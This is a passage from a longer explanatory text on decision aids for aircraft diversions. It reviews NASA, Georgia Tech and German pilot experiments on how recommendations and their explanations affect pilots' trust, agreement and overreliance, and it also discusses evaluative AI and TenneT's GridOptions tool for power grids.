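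A third method fits a simple rule to the opaque model's results. Suppose a neural network ranks Toulouse first, and the rule "choose the longest stop margin" matches the network in 95 of 100 test scenarios. The display shows "Toulouse: longest stop margin, 1,100 m". Toulouse does have the longest margin, but the network may have ranked it first because of its runway surface, which happened to coincide with long stop margins in the training data. If part of the runway closed and the margin fell to 800 m, the fitted rule would select Bordeaux, while the network might still choose Toulouse. By contrast, when Airbus's time rule puts Toulouse ahead, a five-minute delay there must reverse the order, because the system ranks the airports by that rule.

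The designer can test a fitted rule by changing the stop margin and running the network again. The system could do the same in flight and report, "Bordeaux would rank first if the stop margin at Toulouse fell below 700 m." Because the program has checked this statement on the model that made the ranking, it is faithful to the model even though nobody can interpret the network. The statement describes only what would change the order, so the captain still has to decide whether the order makes sense.

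A fitted rule that fails this test may still give the captain a good reason to go to Toulouse, but the display should not present that reason as the network's.

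## NASA's diversion recommenders: testing what explanation does to trust and agreement

A designer can test on a computer whether an explanation is faithful to the model that made the ranking, but finding out how it affects the reader takes an experiment. NASA has run two experiments with airline pilots that varied the explanation itself. CORDIS's account of the JARVIS study does not mention doing this. The NASA pilots were given landing options alone, options with the planner's risk estimate, or options with both the estimate and the planner's reasons.

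An explanation can have three effects that are easy to confuse. Suppose an aid recommends diverting to Bordeaux and gives a reason. The pilots may trust the aid more, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. They may agree with it more often, which here means going to Bordeaux. They may also choose better, which researchers can judge only against a standard other than the aid's own ranking. If the aid is using an old wind report, a persuasive reason could increase trust and agreement but make the choice worse.

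### Ranking by expected deaths

NASA's Emergency Landing Planner (ELP) began as an aid for crews of damaged aircraft. Its designers had in mind United flight 232, which lost all its hydraulics in 1989 and broke up on landing at Sioux City. Damage like that changes how an aircraft flies, so a pilot's intuition about which airport is safest may be wrong.

Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues, in *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft*, measure risk as expected loss of life, so that they can count people on the ground as well as those on board. For each leg of the route, the planner estimates the chance of keeping control:

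P = (c × 0.99 × 0.9ˢ)ᴰ

Here D is the distance in nautical miles, c is the chance of keeping control over one mile, and s is the severity of any storm, icing or turbulence, from 1 to 5 (0 in clear weather). The 0.99 allows for the damage getting worse. The planner multiplies the results for all the legs, along with a further factor for each turn. The chance of failure times the number of people on board gives the expected deaths en route.

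On approach, the planner considers cloud, visibility and the population under the flight path. The decision altitude is where the pilot must see the runway or break off the landing. The cloud factor is 1 if the cloud base is at least 1,000 ft above that altitude, and falls to 0 if the base is right at it. The visibility factor falls from 1 at three miles to 0 at half a mile. A cloud base 600 ft above the decision altitude gives a factor of 0.6, and so does a visibility of two miles. Multiplied together they give 0.36, so two moderate problems can make an approach look very risky.

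On the ground, the aircraft needs about 40 ft of runway for each knot of speed at touchdown. If it lands at 140 knots into a 20-knot headwind, it needs 4,800 ft, but with a 20-knot tailwind it needs 6,400 ft. A 4,800 ft runway would then score 0.75. The planner multiplies this by factors for width, speed and crosswind to get the chance P of a successful landing. With B people on board and emergency facilities f rated from 0 to 1, the expected deaths are

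B × (1 − P²⁻ᶠ)

For 100 people and a 0.8 chance of landing, that is 20 deaths at an airport with good facilities and 36 at one with none.

These numbers are rough. Even with perfect control and clear weather, the 0.99 per mile gives an aircraft only a 37 per cent chance of flying 100 miles. That is hardly credible as a forecast, but the figure is meant to make the planner favour nearer airports, and it does. Meuleau and colleagues wanted only a rough ranking and did not intend to show pilots the numbers.

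If the sick passenger's aircraft were undamaged and the weather and population were similar everywhere, the planner would rank Agen above Toulouse and Bordeaux because Agen is closest and has the least crosswind. Agen's runway is long enough, so the longer stop margins elsewhere do not improve a site's ranking. Medical services count only if the landing goes badly, so the passenger's illness does not affect the ranking.

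Researchers are still extending planners of this kind. The NASA-funded paper *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (Tekaslan and Atkins, 2026) presents one that minimises disruption to other air traffic while accounting for risk on the ground.

### Crews who had to land the aircraft

In 2010, NASA installed the planner in a full-motion simulator of an airliner similar to a Boeing 757. *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment*, by Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues, describes how five professional crews each flew 16 combinations of damage, weather, location and decision aid over two days. Some runs used the full planner, and others used either a list of nearby airports grouped by runway length or a ranked list that ignored weather along the route and gave no flight path. The full planner explained its ranking with two-letter codes, such as RL for a problem with runway length and CE for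 a low cloud ceiling.

In bad weather, crews generally decided faster with the full planner. In a few very difficult cases, they took more than 20 minutes with the simplest list and four to five minutes with the planner. In mild weather, the planner brought no measurable improvement, because a large airport nearby was usually the best choice and crews found it easily. They still preferred the planner and felt it reduced their workload.

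Crews usually kept flying until they landed or lost control, which gave the researchers evidence about the choices that was independent of the planner's score. Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, report that many pilots in this trial preferred long runways even when shorter ones had better weather and wind. Pilots who chose the longer runways in such cases tended to crash. That supports the ranking, but Meuleau and colleagues warn that many of their results are anecdotal. There were few crews, and they became familiar with the scenarios and seemed tired by the second afternoon.

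### A list, a percentage and the reasons

Ho and colleagues suspected that pilots would have avoided those runways if the display had made the risk clearer. They tested three levels of explanation with 12 airline pilots, who worked through six diversions around Denver, presented on slides with no time limit. For each diversion, the pilots rated the safety of five landing options and then ranked them.

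At the control level, pilots saw the weather, runway, route and airport facilities for each option, but no assessment by the planner. The value level added the percentage chance of completing the approach and landing at the first attempt. A pilot who fails can usually try again, so a 34 per cent chance of success does not mean a 66 per cent chance of crashing. At the logic level, the planner also rated the route, approach and runway separately and gave a reason for each rating, such as a crosswind too high for a safe landing. Every pilot used all three levels.

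Trust rose with the amount of explanation. The pilots rated statements such as whether they would feel comfortable relying on the planner in future, and their total was statistically significantly higher at the logic level, which gave reasons, than at the control level. But the control level listed the options in random order, so the pilots were rating their trust in a planner whose ranking they could not see. Comparing the logic level with the value level is a fairer test of the reasons, and that difference was not significant.

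The pilots' safety ratings also moved closer to the planner's, again with a significant difference only between the control and logic levels. All 12 pilots preferred to have the reasons. Their confidence in their own choices was high throughout and did not depend on the explanation. Workload did not differ significantly between levels, although it was lowest with the percentage alone, perhaps because pilots relied on the number and looked at less of the other information.

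In three of the six scenarios, the pilots knew something that the planner did not: a passenger was ill, a windscreen had shattered or the cabin had lost pressure. The planner's first choice was then not the best one. The researchers compared each pilot's ranking with the planner's, and with a combined ranking made from all the pilots' answers. In the table, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

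| Ranking compared with | Control | Value | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, with all the relevant facts | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Planner, missing a relevant fact | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Combined pilots, planner with all the facts | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Combined pilots, planner missing a fact | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

When the planner had all the facts, showing pilots the percentage seemed to bring their rankings closer to the planner's, and adding the reasons had no further effect. When the planner lacked a fact, the reasons seemed to move pilots towards its ranking and away from the one their colleagues favoured. Ho and colleagues suggest that the reasons may have been too convincing. That would be overreliance, but none of the differences between explanation levels in the table was significant, and each figure is based on only about a dozen rankings.

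The combined ranking is also a weak standard. Ho and colleagues call it the ranking of subject matter experts, but it came from the 12 participants, so each pilot was compared with a ranking that their own answers helped to form. The comparison measures only whether the pilots agreed with one another. Their training had also warned them that the planner had no information about the passengers' condition, which a crew would not always be told.

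### Six aircraft at once

The Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner (ACFP) uses the ELP's algorithm at a ground station, where one operator would support several aircraft flying with reduced crews. It evaluates runways within 200 nautical miles of each aircraft. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested it in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, with 12 airline pilots acting as ground operators. In each of six scenarios, a pilot had to find airports for six aircraft under time pressure. The display showed the planner's recommendation alone (the baseline), with a percentage, or with a percentage and reasons. The best option had at least an 80 per cent chance of a successful first landing for half the aircraft, and a 40 to 65 per cent chance for the others.

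Lyons, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design*, analyse the trust ratings from the same experiment, though they count 13 pilots. Trust was highest with reasons and lowest at the baseline. Pilots rated the baseline lower if they had already used a version with more explanation, so some of the effect may come from pilots missing information they had just had. The overall difference remained significant after Lyons and colleagues adjusted for the order of the conditions.

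The computer logs show that when pilots saw only the recommendation, they opened the weather report or approach chart behind it 62 to 65 per cent of the time. When it came with a percentage, with or without reasons, they did so 28 to 44 per cent of the time. For low-risk aircraft, they looked at another airport in 74 per cent of cases with the recommendation alone, 38 per cent with the percentage added, and 37 per cent with both the percentage and reasons. For high-risk aircraft, they did so in 73 to 78 per cent of cases under all three conditions.

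The percentage thus seems to have changed how much pilots checked, while the reasons made almost no further difference. Checking less saves time when the planner is right, but a pilot who skips the weather report loses the chance to notice that the planner has used an old one.

It makes sense that pilots kept looking when the risk was high, because a 55 per cent chance sounds poor and the reasons for it do not show that every other airport is worse. A contrastive explanation could show this briefly, for example "Next best: 48 per cent, stronger crosswind." The planner provided evaluations of other airports only when the pilot requested them.

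Sadler and colleagues found that pilots chose the planner's recommended runway in 73 to 95 per cent of cases, and that explanation had no significant effect on agreement. In their abstract, however, they report that agreement increased with the amount of explanation. Pilots followed the planner significantly less often when the risk was high, although it always recommended the option it estimated to be safest. Nobody compared the pilots' alternatives with an independent judgement, so some of those refusals may have been good decisions.

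### What ground operators wanted to know

An earlier trial of the ELP at a ground station relied on questionnaires. Dao, Koltai and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of a recommender system for single pilot operations*, collected 210 responses from 35 airline pilots who had helped a lone pilot through simulated emergencies, such as a wheel-well fire. Because the script eventually required the crew to take the planner's first choice, the trial could record whether operators approved of that choice but not whether they would have followed it freely.

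The pilots mostly considered the planner's choice appropriate, and in 73 per cent of trials they said they understood the reasons for it. They cited distance, runway size, weather and the available approaches, all of which were factors in the planner's calculation. They also cited familiarity with the airport and deference to the captain, which were not part of the calculation. Dao and colleagues point out that much of this understanding may have come from the pilots' experience rather than from anything the planner displayed.

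Most of the complaints were about missing reasons. One pilot had "no clue why the recommendations were picked". Another wanted to know why the planner had passed over the closest airport.

More than 80 per cent of the pilots checked at least one other airport or runway before accepting the first choice, though 43 per cent of those checked only one. Dao and colleagues take this as a sign of a fair degree of trust, but they also write in their abstract that pilots did not always trust the first recommendation. The figure is consistent with both interpretations, since pilots may check because they distrust a planner or because checking is part of their job.

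### Measuring choices against one expert

In *Development and Evaluation of an Automated Path Planning Aid*, Watts, Christmann and colleagues at Georgia Tech (2012) set out to measure the quality of pilots' choices. Eight airline pilots, acting as first officers, each handled eight emergencies with an aid that listed landing sites by score. In half the runs, they could turn a dial to limit the list to the types of site that suited the emergency. The researchers measured how long each pilot took and where the chosen site stood in a ranking by one expert, a pilot with more than 20,000 flight hours who had unlimited time to study each case.

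The pilots took 110 seconds on average and chose the expert's favourite site in 37 of 64 runs. They were significantly faster in familiar emergencies, such as an engine failure, than in unfamiliar ones, such as a stuck elevator. With the dial, they chose one of the expert's top two sites in 27 of 32 runs, compared with 21 of 32 without it, and took 11 seconds longer. Neither difference was significant, nor was a small reduction in workload. All eight pilots nevertheless said the dial made the aid better or much better.

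A more basic problem with the measure of quality is that the expert also supplied the scores on the display, so the aid's ranking was identical to the standard for judging the pilots. A pilot could have earned a perfect result by always choosing the top site on the list without thinking. The quality measure therefore captured only agreement with the aid and could not reveal errors in its ranking.

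In the onboard fire scenario, only one of the eight pilots chose the expert's favourite. The others may have decided too hastily, or they may have had a good reason to land somewhere else, and a single expert's ranking cannot show which. One participant commented that in a fire the nearest runway is the only information a crew needs.

### Why agreement can rise while choices get worse

The trials measured different outcomes, and few of them gave pilots a bad recommendation to reject:

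| Trial | What the researchers measured | Was the aid ever wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Meuleau and colleagues, simulator | Decision time, success in flying and landing | Not by design |
| Ho and colleagues | Trust, agreement, confidence, workload | Yes, when it lacked a relevant fact |
| Sadler and colleagues; Lyons and colleagues | Trust, checking, agreement | Not by its own risk estimates |
| Dao and colleagues | Opinions about the recommendation | Not by design |
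| Watts and colleagues | Time, workload, match with one expert | No, it displayed that expert's ranking |

A hypothetical case shows why tests of explanations need to include bad recommendations. Suppose an aid's first choice is the best airport in 80 of 100 diversions. Without explanations, pilots accept 72 of the 80 good recommendations and 8 of the 20 bad ones, and they find the best airport whenever they reject a bad one. They therefore agree with the aid 80 times and choose the best airport 84 times. If explanations lead them to accept 77 of the good recommendations and 18 of the bad ones, agreement rises to 95, but they choose the best airport only 79 times, one fewer than if they had always followed the aid.

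A trial can detect this only if it includes bad recommendations and separately counts how often pilots accept them. The researchers also need an independent way to decide which recommendations are bad. For a damaged aircraft, they can let the crew fly the approach and see whether the landing succeeds. For a sick passenger, all three landings might succeed, so the better measure would be how soon the passenger reached a hospital that could treat the illness.

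## An experiment with 32 pilots: does a ranking help or distort the decision?

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) gave pilots a bad recommendation as well as good ones. They also tested a diversion aid that points out problems at each airport without recommending any. The 32 professional pilots came from four German airlines. All but two were first officers, and half had handled at most one diversion. Each pilot worked alone at a desktop A320 simulator, with the aid on a tablet beside it, and thought aloud. The pilots said which airport they would divert to but did not fly there.

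The idea of an aid without recommendations came from earlier interviews in which Zhang and colleagues asked pilots how they handle diversions. Even in normal flight, pilots think about airports, watch the weather around them and keep a backup plan ready. An aid could help with that work before anything goes wrong, an approach the researchers call continuous support.

### Four versions of one aid

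Every version showed a map and a table of nearby airports with runway, weather, flight time and remaining fuel. Eight pilots used each version:

| Version | In normal flight | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | Plain table, nearest airport first |
| Recommendations | Nothing | Up to three recommended airports, best first, with coloured warnings |
| Continuous support | Table with coloured warnings | Warnings adjusted to the emergency, nearest airport first |
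| Both | Table with coloured warnings | Up to three recommended airports, best first, with coloured warnings |

A value turned yellow if it barely met a criterion and red if it failed. The criteria depended on the type of emergency the pilot selected. For example, a 16-knot crosswind might get no colour in normal flight but a warning after an engine failure.

The recommendations came from a weighted sum that the researchers had tuned by hand. Each criterion had a subscore made of straight-line pieces, and missing a requirement cost more than exceeding it earned. For a criterion with threshold t on which higher values are better, the simplest subscore of this kind is

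s = a(x − t) if x ≥ t, and s = b(x − t) if x < t, with b greater than a

Suppose the aid wants a stop margin of at least 300 m. It gives 1 point for every 100 m above that and takes away 4 for every 100 m below. It also wants at most 15 knots of crosswind and 20 minutes of flight time, and for both of these it gives half a point per unit under the limit and takes away 2 per unit over. With equal weights, and leaving out medical services, the three airports would score:

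| | Bordeaux | Toulouse | Agen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop margin | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| Crosswind | 3.5 | −6 | 4.5 |
| Flight time, limit 20 min | −8 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **1.5** | **2** | **5.5** |
| Flight time, limit 25 min | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| **Total with the longer limit** | **10** | **4.5** | **8** |

Adding five minutes to one limit moves Bordeaux from last place to first. Zhang and colleagues say that with so many criteria, their score was as hard to follow as a neural network, even though the program did not learn from data.

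### Casablanca and Hanover

All pilots flew the same three scenarios in the same order. In the first, an engine failed on the way from Geneva to London. The aid recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose it. The researchers had intended this recommendation to be a good one that would build some trust.

In the second scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the aid recommended Casablanca. The researchers expected pilots to resist this because four other pilots who had discussed the scenarios beforehand preferred to stay in Europe. But 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no recommendations or warnings. Fourteen said they would normally prefer Faro in Portugal, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer.

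The third scenario contained the bad recommendation. About an hour before landing, the pilots learned that a power cut had closed their destination, Hamburg. The aid ranked Hanover first. Hanover is the usual alternate and has good ground connections to Hamburg, but other aircraft bound for Hamburg also needed somewhere to land. In the real event behind the scenario, Hanover had filled up. The aid had no traffic data, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information in the table. Pilots who said they would check the traffic learned that Hanover was running out of room.

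| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Relative risk (95% interval) | p | Gave traffic as a reason to avoid Hanover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 1 | – | 5 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 6 (0.92 to 39.18) | 0.02 | 2 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 4 (0.56 to 28.40) | 0.14 | 3 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 3 (0.39 to 23.07) | 0.28 | 5 |

The relative risk is the share of pilots who made the mistake divided by the share in the baseline group. The p-value is the probability of an increase at least this large if the version made no difference.

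No explanation of the score could have exposed the mistake, because the score did not include traffic. A pilot could have checked every figure for Hanover, as Fok and Weld recommend in their argument about verifiability, and still overlooked the other aircraft. Displaying a question such as "Where is everyone else going now that Hamburg is closed?" might have helped.

### What eight pilots per version can show

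The result for recommendations is suggestive, but it depends on very few pilots. If one more pilot in that group had thought of the traffic, the p-value would have been 0.06 instead of 0.02. The researchers tested only for an increase and did not correct for making three comparisons. The interval for the relative risk includes 1, which means no effect, but this kind of interval is unreliable with such small groups. The Wilson method, which Zhang and colleagues use for the error bars in their chart, gives a plausible range of 41 to 93 per cent for the true rate with recommendations and 2 to 47 per cent for the baseline.

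There is much less evidence that adding continuous support made the recommendations safer. The result was six of eight with continuous support and three of eight without it, for which the same test gives p = 0.16. A trial would need about 30 pilots per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size.

As the last column of the table shows, only five of the seven baseline pilots who avoided Hanover mentioned traffic. The other two preferred Berlin because it was closer, and so avoided the problem without noticing it. Five pilots with both kinds of support also mentioned traffic, which makes that group as alert to it as the baseline. Only two pilots with recommendations alone did, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Some pilots may also have thought of traffic without saying so.

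Zhang and colleagues count it as overreliance whenever a pilot chose Hanover without considering traffic. The term fits the pilots who saw Hanover recommended, but only loosely fits the four with continuous support, and it cannot apply to the baseline pilot, who had no assessment from the aid to rely on. The airline's preference may also have influenced these choices, because pilots who asked learned that the company would accept Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf.

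The coloured warnings also seem to have influenced pilots. Berlin's runways were slightly wet, and the aid showed their braking action, "medium to good", in red. Baseline pilots saw the same words without the colour and dismissed them with little or no comment. Many of the others found the red hard to ignore, although they also considered the runways acceptable. One pilot with continuous support said she had looked at Hanover because red never looks good. The warning faithfully explained Berlin's lower score, and she had good reason to disregard it, but it still drew her towards Hanover, the worse airport.

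### Reasoning from the facts and from the answer

Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to the direction in which pilots reason. Pilots can reason forward from the situation, thinking of possible airports and working towards a choice in the order that FORDEC teaches, or backward from the recommended airport, looking for anything wrong with it. Pilots who reason backward can easily miss a problem that the display doesn't show.

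The difference was clearest in the heart-attack scenario. Many pilots with recommendations alone took Casablanca from the top of the list and then checked it. Five of the eight with continuous support alone used a plan they had made before the passenger fell ill. Six of the eight with both treated the recommendation as confirmation of an airport they already had in mind. All these pilots chose Casablanca, so the direction of their reasoning did not affect the result here.

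It may have affected the result at Hamburg. Of the eight pilots who were given only recommendations, three set them aside and worked out their own options. Two of those three thought of the traffic, and none of the other five did. However, pilots who ignore a recommendation may be the ones who would have thought of the traffic anyway.

A captain who considers only one airport can still be reasoning forward. Zhang and colleagues describe research on experts who think of one suitable option, imagine carrying it out, and look for another only if they find a fault. A captain who thinks of Toulouse and checks it this way is reasoning forward. When a machine suggests Toulouse, the captain can make the same check but skips the step of coming up with the option from their own knowledge of the situation.

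Continuous support helped less when something interrupted the pilot's planning. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine. By then the aircraft had moved, and they had to reorient themselves. Before the Hamburg closure, most had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing. Their plans were useless because they needed an airport near Hamburg instead.

### Decision times

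The researchers expected recommendations to save time. They measured from the moment a pilot called up the aid, or switched it to emergency mode, until the pilot announced a decision:

| Scenario | Comparison | Time saved (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Recommendations against baseline | 85 s (−4 to 174) | 0.066 |
| Engine failure | Continuous support against baseline | 99 s (10 to 188) | 0.025 |
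| Engine failure | Both against baseline | 119 s (30 to 208) | 0.006 |
| Heart attack | Both against recommendations | 82 s (−6 to 170) | 0.073 |

The versions did not differ clearly when Hamburg closed, because the pilots were in no hurry. In the heart-attack scenario, the baseline was about as fast as recommendations alone or continuous support alone. Most pilots just checked the nearest airport, which they could do with a plain table.

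The 82-second saving is statistically significant at the 0.1 threshold used in *Beyond Recommendations*, but not at the more usual 0.05. The study therefore provides fairly good evidence that extra support speeds up a decision between several reasonable airports, but only weak evidence that continuous support makes recommendations faster to use.

The measured time also excluded the time that pilots with continuous support spent on the table during normal flight. Moving work from an emergency to a quiet period is useful, but the other two groups could not open the table in advance. Pilots with continuous support may have benefited from the warnings or from seeing the table earlier. A fifth group with a plain table throughout the flight would have separated these two effects.

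### "Does that include the approach?"

Thirty of the 32 pilots considered the quick overview the aid's greatest benefit, and even the baseline gave them that. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. All the pilots accepted the coloured warnings, though seven stressed that a warning has to make sense.

The pilots mostly asked what the numbers meant. Seventeen wanted to know exactly what the aid had taken into account. They asked whether the time to an airport included the approach, whether the fuel on arrival included the final reserve, and whether the stop margin allowed for the fault. Only three asked why the aid recommended a particular airport. Four asked how it weighted the criteria, and four asked why it had highlighted something. Comparing 17 with 3 overstates the difference, because only half the pilots saw recommendations.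 The coloured warnings may also have already answered some of the "why" questions.

Such details can change both a ranking and its justification. "Toulouse is 4 min closer than Bordeaux" is a good reason only if both times cover the same part of the flight. If Bordeaux's 24 minutes included a six-minute approach and Toulouse's 20 minutes did not, Toulouse would be two minutes further away. With a final reserve of 1,101 kg, as on the Ryanair flight to Manchester, "1,500 kg on arrival" could mean either 1,500 kg or only 399 kg above the reserve. A label such as "to touchdown" or "above final reserve" would remove the ambiguity before any explanation of the ranking.

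### Editing the criteria until the favourite wins

Pilots who saw recommendations could change the criteria behind them. They did so in at least five decisions, either because they disagreed with a preset value or because their favourite airport was missing from the recommendations. They then removed or relaxed criteria they considered not critical. Pilots whose favourite was recommended took this as confirmation that they were right.

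In the example above, a pilot who prefers Bordeaux can raise the flight-time limit from 20 to 25 minutes, and Bordeaux will come first. The new ranking is weak confirmation of the pilot's choice because the pilot supplied all the information in it.

But the change can be informative, because it shows that Bordeaux is the best choice only if 24 minutes is soon enough for the passenger. The other pilot can then dispute whether it is. One participant could not get his favourite recommended whatever he tried, which led him to reconsider. An aid could display the change beside the result, as in "Bordeaux first if 25 min is acceptable; Agen first at 20 min", so that the captain could include that condition in the justification. These edits applied only to the diversion in progress, and a lasting change to the criteria would need more scrutiny.

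### Poor suggestions in the 1990s

Earlier experiments had shown that a computer's suggestion can draw pilots towards a poor plan. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to change an aircraft's route, mostly to avoid bad weather. Ten pilots used each of three designs. In the first, they drew a route on a map and the computer calculated fuel and arrival time. In the second, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. The third had all these functions and also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original.

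In the third of four cases, the computer's suggestion was poor because the program treated the weather forecast as certain. The experimenters wanted to know whether pilots who were automatically shown the suggestion would forget that forecasts are uncertain. *Beyond Recommendations* used the same kind of test at Hamburg, with a program that left out something any pilot would know.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues report that one of the designs caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. With ten pilots per design, that could be as few as four pilots against one, but the researchers also studied 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) conclude from both groups that an early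 suggestion affects how people assess the situation as well as how they evaluate the alternatives. That would explain why leaving the final decision to a human is not enough. The suggestion may already have determined which facts the pilot looked at.

Two pilots' comments from the first case show the alternative. One, who had only the drawing tool, compared routes north and south of a storm. While he was drawing the southern route, it occurred to him, without any prompt, that the storm might move further south than forecast, and he allowed for that. The other looked at the radar, decided to go north, and only then asked the computer for a route, which he used to test his own. The two routes were much alike, and he accepted the computer's after checking the weather along it.

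### Evaluative AI

Miller, whose survey of explanation influenced Airbus's scheme, has since proposed that decision aids stop giving recommendations. According to Zhang and colleagues, he argues that recommendations take control away from people and do not fit the way they make decisions. His alternative, evaluative AI, helps people assess their own hypotheses. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* describes it as giving evidence for and against a range of options, instead of a recommendation that the user can only accept or reject.

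A pilot considering Agen might read "For: 14 min, 6 kt crosswind. Against: 250 m stop margin, limited medical services." Bordeaux and Toulouse would have similar displays, and none of the three would be marked as best. This suits an operator who has to justify the choice, because the display includes the objections that the other pilot or an investigator is likely to raise. The difficulty, as with DECMAK's lists of advantages, is that the operator must still judge which side is stronger.

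A display without a recommendation isn't neutral either. Someone still has to decide that a 250 m stop margin counts against Agen, and the red warning for Berlin shows how much such a decision can matter. The order of the table matters too. With continuous support, the nearest airport came first, which amounts to a ranking on a single criterion.

Zhang and colleagues think evaluative AI is most useful when the hard part of a decision is generating and comparing hypotheses, as in medical diagnosis. For their pilots, the hard part was gathering information. They propose that designers first find out which step of a decision is difficult and support it, and that any recommendation should come late in the process, as a confirmation or a challenge.

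### GridOptions: a choice of plans for a power grid

The Dutch grid operator TenneT has put a tool of this kind into a control room. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes how it helps operators prevent congestion, when power lines carry more than their limits allow. Operators can often relieve an overloaded line by changing the connections inside a substation to reroute power. This costs much less than paying power stations to change their output, but there are too many combinations to try by hand. The first version covers a part of the 110 kV grid with nine controllable substations.

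In the evening, the tool looks for plans for the next day. Each plan specifies how the substations are connected at every hour. The program

1. calculates the flow on every line for all permitted configurations, both in normal operation and after the failure of any one element;
2. keeps configurations that stay within the limits for as many hours as possible, and makes sure that every hour has some;
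3. draws many random sets of weights for the objectives, and finds the plan with the lowest total cost for each set;
4. groups similar plans, and picks from each group the best on each objective, the best on average and those with the fewest changes during the day;
5. recalculates the selected plans with the more exact software that operators already use.

Two of the five objectives concern the load on the lines, with and without a failure. The other three are to change the configuration at few times of day, operate few switches at each change, and keep substations close to their normal arrangement.

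The third step is a shortest-path problem. Suppose the normal configuration loads the busiest line to 80 per cent of its limit in the morning, 98 at midday and 80 in the evening, while an alternative gives 90, 85 and 90. The program looks for the plan with the lowest total, adding up the loads and a penalty for each change of configuration. Keeping the normal configuration all day gives 258. Switching to the alternative at midday and back again gives 245 plus two penalties. If the penalty is 5 points, the total is 255 and the program switches. If it is 10, the total is 265 and the program keeps the normal configuration. Each set of weights gives one plan, and the tool tries many sets to find plans that suit different priorities.

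The same method would make the ranking of the three airports less dependent on one choice of weights. Equal weights put Bordeaux first, extra weight on flight time puts Agen first, and a weight of 0.40 on stop margin and 0.20 on each of the other criteria puts Toulouse first. The aid could show all three airports with the priority that favours each.

GridOptions usually selects 20 to 30 plans a day. For each plan, a dashboard shows the highest load at each hour, the number of substations to change and how far the plan departs from the normal arrangement. Values above warning thresholds appear in yellow or red. Operators can sort and filter the plans, and open the detailed results for any hour. This gives them a good basis for justifying a choice, because they can point to the overload that a plan removes and the switching it requires.

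Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often reduce the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent, and that the tool's plans are significantly better than the plans operators often consider. They developed the dashboard with operators, who asked for several of its features. Their evidence covers the quality of the plans and the acceptance of the tool, but they report no experiment on whether the dashboard helps operators choose better plans, notice bad ones or decide faster.

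They also found that a new set of unfamiliar plans every day could overload the operators, who have to understand a plan thoroughly before using it. The first deployment therefore has a fixed shortlist, and the tool calculates every day how those plans would perform. The team updates the list less often, perhaps once a month, after reviewing new plans with operators.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who include Viebahn, say that GridOptions applies evaluative AI, but Viebahn and colleagues' own description doesn't mention the idea and says that the tool "recommends" actions. GridOptions shows several options with their advantages and drawbacks, which is one part of evaluative AI, but it doesn't yet support another part, evaluating the user's own hypotheses. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want future versions to let users enter a plan and compare it with the tool's, and to show how uncertain the tool's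 results are. Development of the algorithms continues, for example in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026), which defines the problem with four objectives.

### When seconds count

TenneT's operators plan for the next day and can wait an hour for the computer. A crew with a fire on board does not have the five minutes it takes to read 30 plans at ten seconds each. One pilot in the German study said that there is no time for a full FORDEC analysis when fuel is short, and that the decisions pilots then make by gut feeling are often not the best. Fourteen pilots said that recommendations or a ranking helped them focus quickly on good options. In NASA's simulator trial, the full planner also saved crews many minutes in a few very difficult cases.

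A recommendation helps only if the time it saves outweighs the harm from its mistakes. Suppose it saves a crew 82 seconds but sometimes sends them to an airport four minutes further away than the one they would have chosen. If that happens in more than about a third of diversions, the crew loses time on average. When a patient is having a heart attack, a recommendation that in rare cases adds a few minutes may be acceptable, but one that occasionally leads to a runway that is too short is not, however much time it saves.

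A recommendation may also save little time when the choice is simple. In the heart attack scenario, pilots given a plain list sorted by flight time decided about as quickly as those given only recommendations. For such cases, the aid could remove airports that break a hard limit and put the nearest of the rest first, a ranking that any pilot can check and explain.

The case for a full recommendation is stronger in an emergency where the nearest airport may be the wrong choice and the pilot's intuition is unreliable, such as severe damage to the aircraft. Here the aid should recommend an airport at once and show the main argument against it. When Hamburg closes an hour before landing, the aid can wait until the pilots have named their own choice. One captain in the study compared this with asking the first officer for an opinion before giving his own, so that the first officer does not simply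 agree. In other experiments, people made fewer mistakes when they had to decide before seeing a recommendation, but they disliked it. Pilots might object less if the aid made them wait only when they had time to spare, which it could judge from the type of emergency they already tell it.

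## Learning from the operator: changing the knowledge base after feedback

A captain who overrules a ranking may know something the aid's knowledge base lacks. Suppose the preference rules put Toulouse first for the sick passenger, but the aircraft also has a jammed rudder, which no rule covers. The captain rejects Toulouse because the aircraft can no longer land in the 18-knot crosswind there, and flies to Bordeaux instead. Unless someone changes the rules, the next crew with the same fault will get the same recommendation.

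The captain's objection could change the aid in three scopes:

| Scope | What changes | For how long | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| This request | The aid drops Toulouse and ranks the rest | Until landing | The captain |
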